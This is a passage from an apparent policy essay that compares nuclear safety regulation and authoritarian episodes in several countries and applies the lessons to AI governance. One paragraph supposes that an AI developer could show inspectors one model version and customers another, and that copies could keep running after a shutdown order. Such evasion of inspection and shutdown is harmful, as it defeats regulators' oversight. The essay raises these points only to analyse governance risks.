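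Regulatory independence also did not prevent a long-running fraud. Creusot Forge, a foundry that the state-controlled company Areva later owned, made large metal parts for reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the regulator, ASN, warned EDF about irregularities there in December 2005, but commercial production stopped only in late 2016. By then, ASN reported, a review it had requested had found problems in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about fifty of them apparently in use in French plants. ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) counted 89 irregularities affecting EDF's working reactors. ASN did use its power by making the restart of reactors depend on specific results from the review, but this came about eleven years after the first warning.

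France's standard designs also had the drawback that one fault could affect many reactors. In late 2021 EDF found unexpected cracks in the safety pipes of one reactor, and then in another of a different series. It shut down all four reactors of the type it considered most vulnerable and stopped several others early for inspection. Reactor outages in 2022 were unprecedented in number and length, partly because of other maintenance. ASN praised EDF's response, but had warned as early as 2013 that the electricity system needed spare capacity in case of such a fault. Spare capacity makes it much easier for a regulator to order a shutdown.

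France reorganized its supervision again in January 2025, merging ASN with the institute that supplied its technical expertise to form a new authority, ASNR (2026). Lorino questions how the merger will affect public participation and whether cost and delay will now come before safety, but it is too early to tell.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

South Korea also has a single state-controlled operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power. It repeatedly built similar reactors, and its construction costs fell over time while those in the United States and France rose.

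In November 2012 the company disclosed that suppliers had used forged quality certificates for thousands of small parts, mostly in two reactors at Yeonggwang, and the government shut both down. More seriously, the regulator learned in May 2013 that a testing firm had falsified results for cables that carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. The regulator stopped two reactors and kept two more from starting. By October prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including employees of the operator and of a sister company that was supposed to check the test reports.

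In this case the state-controlled group bought the parts and checked much of the paperwork itself. An outsider's tip exposed the problem with the cables. The regulator was a new commission. Until 2011 the science ministry, which also funded nuclear research, had supervised safety. The commission acted quickly after the tip, but the forgeries went back about ten years.

The fraud led to no accident, and France, whose regulator is older, had similar forgeries. But it shows why a reactor program with standard designs and a single buyer needs outside inspection, since one dishonest supplier can put the same bad part in several reactors.

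### Fukushima and Onagawa

Japan left its nuclear plants mostly to private regional utilities. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power and also housed the agency that regulated it. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down.

A parliamentary commission reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The company and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant could cut off all its power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 meters, when the plant could withstand only 5.7 meters. The company asked for more studies, and the regulator did not force it to act.

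An earlier case shows the problem with METI more clearly. In 2000 an inspector who had worked at Fukushima told the ministry that TEPCO had falsified safety records. Officials passed the inspector's name to the company and took two years to make the affair public.

Private ownership by itself doesn't explain Fukushima. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicenter and was hit by a wave of about 13 meters, but it shut down safely. Its private owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 meters above the sea, partly because one of the company's executives had insisted on preparing for a very large tsunami. The two plants had the same regulator and the same kind of owner, so much of the difference must come from their sites and the judgment of the people who built them.

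### What tracks safety

| Country | Owner of the plants | Supervisor | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, to 1986 | The state | Inside the ministry that designed reactors, then a weak separate committee | Chernobyl |
| France | One state utility | Answered to ministers, independent from 2006 | Forged records, cracks in many reactors |
| South Korea | One state-controlled company | Science ministry, then a separate commission from 2011 | Forged certificates |
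| Japan, to 2011 | Mostly private utilities | Inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Fukushima |

Single ownership was not consistently linked to safety in these four countries. Three of them had it, and their safety records ranged from the Soviet Union's, which included Chernobyl, to France's, which was fairly good. The other major accident happened in the country with private owners.

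The regulator's legal independence explains the safety record somewhat better, since both disasters happened where the regulator was weak or belonged to a ministry with an interest in nuclear power. But France had a good safety record for decades without a legally independent regulator, and the Soviet regulatory committee had been formally separate for two or three years when Chernobyl exploded.

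Safety best matches the presence of a national regulator with enough technical skill to find faults and enough power to stop a nuclear plant. France had one by the time of the Creusot affair, and South Korea's commission behaved like one in 2013. Legal independence probably helps such a regulator survive a change of ministers. The link between strong regulators and safety is partly circular, though, because people tend to call a regulator weak after it has failed. If the tsunami had been smaller, observers might still describe Japan's regulator as strict and competent.

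Four countries also provide little statistical evidence. Japan had accumulated about 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before Fukushima. If the true rate everywhere were one major accident per 1,500 reactor-years, South Korea would still have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one in its roughly 600 reactor-years up to the early 2020s. France would have had about a one-in-five chance in its roughly 2,400. Luck could therefore easily explain South Korea's record and plausibly explain France's.

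The history of warnings is more informative than the number of accidents. In the Soviet Union, France and Japan, the authorities had been told of serious problems years before they acted. The countries differed in whether anyone had the power and the will to act before an accident forced them to.

### How much of this carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private developers do much of the work, and that the technology is digital, hard to detect and changing fast. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also informative.

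Copying weakens the regulator's most important power, which is to shut a system down. Nobody can start up a copy of a reactor the day after a French inspector suspends it, but a company that switches off an AI model may leave thousands of copies running elsewhere. Copying also makes cheating easier. Korean investigators could pull out suspect cables and test them again, but an AI developer could show inspectors one version of a model, give customers another, and replace the evidence within minutes.

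The speed of AI development is an even bigger problem. If an AI regulator took eleven years to follow up a warning, as happened at Creusot Forge, the model would be out of use long before then, and its successors might have the same fault. An AI inspector may have only weeks to study each new system, while a nuclear inspector can spend a career on a few designs.

How easily a developer can conceal its AI work depends on what it is hiding. A large data center is easy to find, but a police force that starts using AI to select suspects may look no different from the outside. Secrecy can also fail against determined rivals. Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extreme security. A latecomer that put its AI work in one secret laboratory might hide that work more successfully from its own citizens than from foreign governments.

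The nuclear lesson about owners who inspect themselves probably applies to AI too, because it doesn't depend on physics. A government that owns the national AI company will be embarrassed when inspectors find a fault, and its ministers can put pressure on the inspectors. Most latecomers import their models, however, so for them the question is whether a regulator can overrule the government bodies that buy AI systems, which may include the police, the army and the tax office.

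Those agencies can also detain people or take their property. An AI system might help a president arrest opponents, which a reactor can't do, so the choice of who controls AI has political consequences that the nuclear record doesn't cover.

### Park Chung-hee's self-coup

South Korea's heavy-industry drive followed a seizure of power by Park Chung-hee, who was already president. He had led a military coup in 1961 and then won three elections. In the last, in 1971, he beat Kim Dae-jung by only about eight percentage points, and the constitution barred him from running again.

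On October 17, 1972, Park declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution. Political scientists call this a self-coup, in which an elected leader uses force to escape the legal limits on the office. In November, with martial law still in force, voters approved a new constitution. It had an electoral college choose the president, removed term limits and in effect let Park pick a third of the assembly. The college elected him in December with all but two of its 2,359 votes. He announced the industrial drive the next month.

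O Won-chol, who planned much of the drive, later argued that it could not have happened without the new constitution. The constitution did make it easier for Park to hold down wages, force unwilling companies into new industries and ignore voters who wanted the money spent on something else.

But the timing fits Park's wish to stay in office at least as well. South Korea had already passed laws to promote steel, shipbuilding and electronics, and had begun building the Pohang steel mill in 1970, while Park still had to win elections. Exports had also grown very quickly in the 1960s. Choi and Levchenko estimated a gain of only a few percent from the drive's subsidized loans, so even if the drive needed a dictator, that would not show that South Korea needed one to grow rich.

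The government severely repressed political dissent. From 1974, anyone who criticized the constitution could go to prison for up to fifteen years. In April 1975, the government hanged eight men convicted of plotting a communist revolt, less than a day after the Supreme Court upheld their sentences. A court cleared the men in 2007.

### How three states gave up central power

Park's death in 1979 ended the drive but not military rule. General Chun Doo-hwan took over, and in May 1980 soldiers killed well over a hundred people while putting down an uprising in Gwangju. In June 1987 students, workers and office employees held mass protests, and the government agreed to direct presidential elections. South Korea has changed its leaders by election ever since.

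Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, ended 38 years of martial law in July 1987. It had already tolerated a new opposition party that was technically illegal. Voters elected a whole new legislature in 1992 and chose the president directly in 1996. In 2000 the Kuomintang lost the presidential election and gave up the presidency.

The governments gave up economic powers more gradually. South Korea sold most of its shares in the commercial banks in the early 1980s, but officials kept influencing loans for years. Taiwan licensed new private banks in 1991.

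The Soviet leadership began to loosen control at about the same time. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed small private businesses in 1988 and contested elections in 1989, and the Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power in 1990. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

One reason for the difference is that South Korea and Taiwan had large private economies. When the generals withdrew, Hyundai still had managers, customers and a reason to build ships. Soviet factories got their supplies and orders through the ministries, so weakening the ministries disrupted production. Private employment also gave many Koreans and Taiwanese an income that did not come directly from the state. In 1944, Lange and Lerner had considered such income important for freedom.

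There are other explanations. The United States protected both South Korea and Taiwan and pressed them to reform, while the Soviet Union had to hold together many nations that had not chosen to join it. China is a problem for any theory that relies on private business, because it has had a large private sector for decades and the Communist Party has kept its political monopoly. Although private ownership doesn't make rulers want to give up central power, it seems to make doing so easier.

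### Does late development breed authoritarian rule?

Some scholars would say that Park's dictatorship was a result of Korea's late development. E-International Relations' *Why Late-Development Breeds Authoritarianism* starts from Gerschenkron's view that latecomers need a strong coordinator, usually the state. It argues that business owners depend on that state for money, and that both fear the large working class that sudden industrialization creates. British merchants had bargained with their king for political rights, but German and Korean industrialists sided with the government against labor.

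The article draws on the political scientist Atul Kohli, who contrasted South Korea with India and Brazil, where governments had to satisfy many groups at once and industry grew more slowly. The article adds that South Korea's economy took off under authoritarian rule, before the country became a democracy.

This pattern is real, but the theory does not explain several cases well. Sweden and Denmark industrialized late and became democracies at about the same time. Many authoritarian latecomers stayed poor, so repression was not enough to produce growth. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after they grew richer, as predicted by modernization theory, the older theory that the article's theory is meant to replace.

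A rival explanation is the early spread of modern weapons. In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on The Journal of Politics blog, Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender summarize their results from data on the spread of arms technology to all countries since 1850. Outside Western Europe, governments usually adopted modern weapons much faster than other modern technology, so rulers could arm themselves before their countries had many educated citizens, independent businesses or organized workers to oppose them. Hariri and Wingender call this a "coercive imbalance" and find that it led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt officials.

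Weapons may be a result of authoritarian rule as well as a cause, since dictators have good reason to buy them. Hariri and Wingender address this by predicting when each country would get new weapons from when they were invented and how they spread geographically. The method works only if geography affects politics through weapons alone. A country close to the source of new arms may also be more exposed to political ideas, trade and invasion, so some doubt remains about whether weapons cause authoritarian rule.

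The two explanations have different policy implications. If late development itself requires a strong state allied with business, a latecomer may have to choose between growth and freedom. If the cause is weapons, it can subsidize compute or train engineers without much political danger, but should be careful about what it buys for the police. AI can be used for both development and coercion. A government can import a system that searches millions of messages long before most of the country's farms and clinics use AI, which would create the same kind of coercive imbalance.

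### Rulers who need fewer people

Centralized rule ended in South Korea and Taiwan partly because their rulers depended on other people. A president needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going, and loses power when enough of them refuse.

In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building. Soldiers also held back in Seoul on December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Many moved slowly or avoided confronting the crowd, legislators got into the National Assembly building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in within about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who had not tried very hard to carry out their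 orders.

AI could remove much of this protection. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that it could lead to a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain. They worry partly that agencies would automate decisions that officials now make with some discretion. An official who thinks an order is illegal can delay it, leak it or resign, whereas software that a ruler controls may carry it out.

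If machines replace military commanders, fewer people can refuse to help a ruler carry out a coup. A rough calculation suggests how much this might matter. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If machines that always obey replace 17 of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or 73%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent and the difference would probably be smaller.

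Money could have a similar effect. Many scholars believe that oil helps autocrats stay in power because they don't have to tax their citizens, although recent work disputes this, according to E-International Relations. If AI did most of a country's work and the state owned the AI, the government could pay its bills even during a general strike. Such centralized power might last much longer than Park's did. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect, a ruler that secure would also have less reason to block new technology, so the country might be rich as well as unfree.

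Most latecomers are still some way from this. Their rulers would need foreign chips, and often foreign models and technicians, so they would depend on a supplier instead of their own citizens. A foreign government could use that leverage to protect the citizens, but it could just as easily prefer a cooperative dictator. Even a government that wanted to protect them could not withdraw an open-weight model that the secret police had already downloaded.

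The danger also exists when the state owns no AI companies. A president who controls the army can order it to buy automated weapons from a private firm. State ownership makes this easier, because a state-owned company can hardly refuse to supply them, but it matters less than who can authorize the use of such systems and who can stop it.

### Weak states and private monopolies

Keeping the state weak would not make people safe. Bullock and colleagues worry as much about an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority because companies, criminals or other groups have gained more from AI than it has. Its citizens may have strong legal rights that no court can enforce.

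Some latecomers have dealt with companies that were stronger than their governments. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader who wanted better terms in Honduras, paid for an armed expedition that helped overthrow its government. Fruit companies later controlled many of the country's railways and ports. An AI company that ran a small country's hospitals, banks and tax system could have similar power over it without using armed force.

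This is a good argument for a capable state, especially for countries whose main suppliers are foreign. But it does little to justify a state monopoly, which would combine the company's hold over essential services with the government's control of the police. Hadshar and Davidson raised the same objection to a single American project. A government can restrain a private monopoly by enforcing competition law, keeping a second supplier and signing contracts it can exit.

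The powers a state needs to govern AI can have limits that state ownership usually lacks. France gave its nuclear commissioners fixed terms and had different politicians appoint them. South Korea's 1987 constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the assembly votes for it, and President Yoon's opponents used that rule in 2024. But these rules only work if people follow them. President Park had no constitutional right to dissolve the assembly in 1972, but he was able to do it because the army obeyed him.

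Bullock and colleagues therefore want people to keep meaningful oversight of government AI. A latecomer could require a human officer to approve every arrest and every use of force, and a judge to approve searches of private data. This would be slower and more expensive than full automation, and a ruler could repeal the rule. Repealing it would do less harm at first if the country still had the officers and judges, because the ruler would still need them to do the work even after abolishing their right to refuse.
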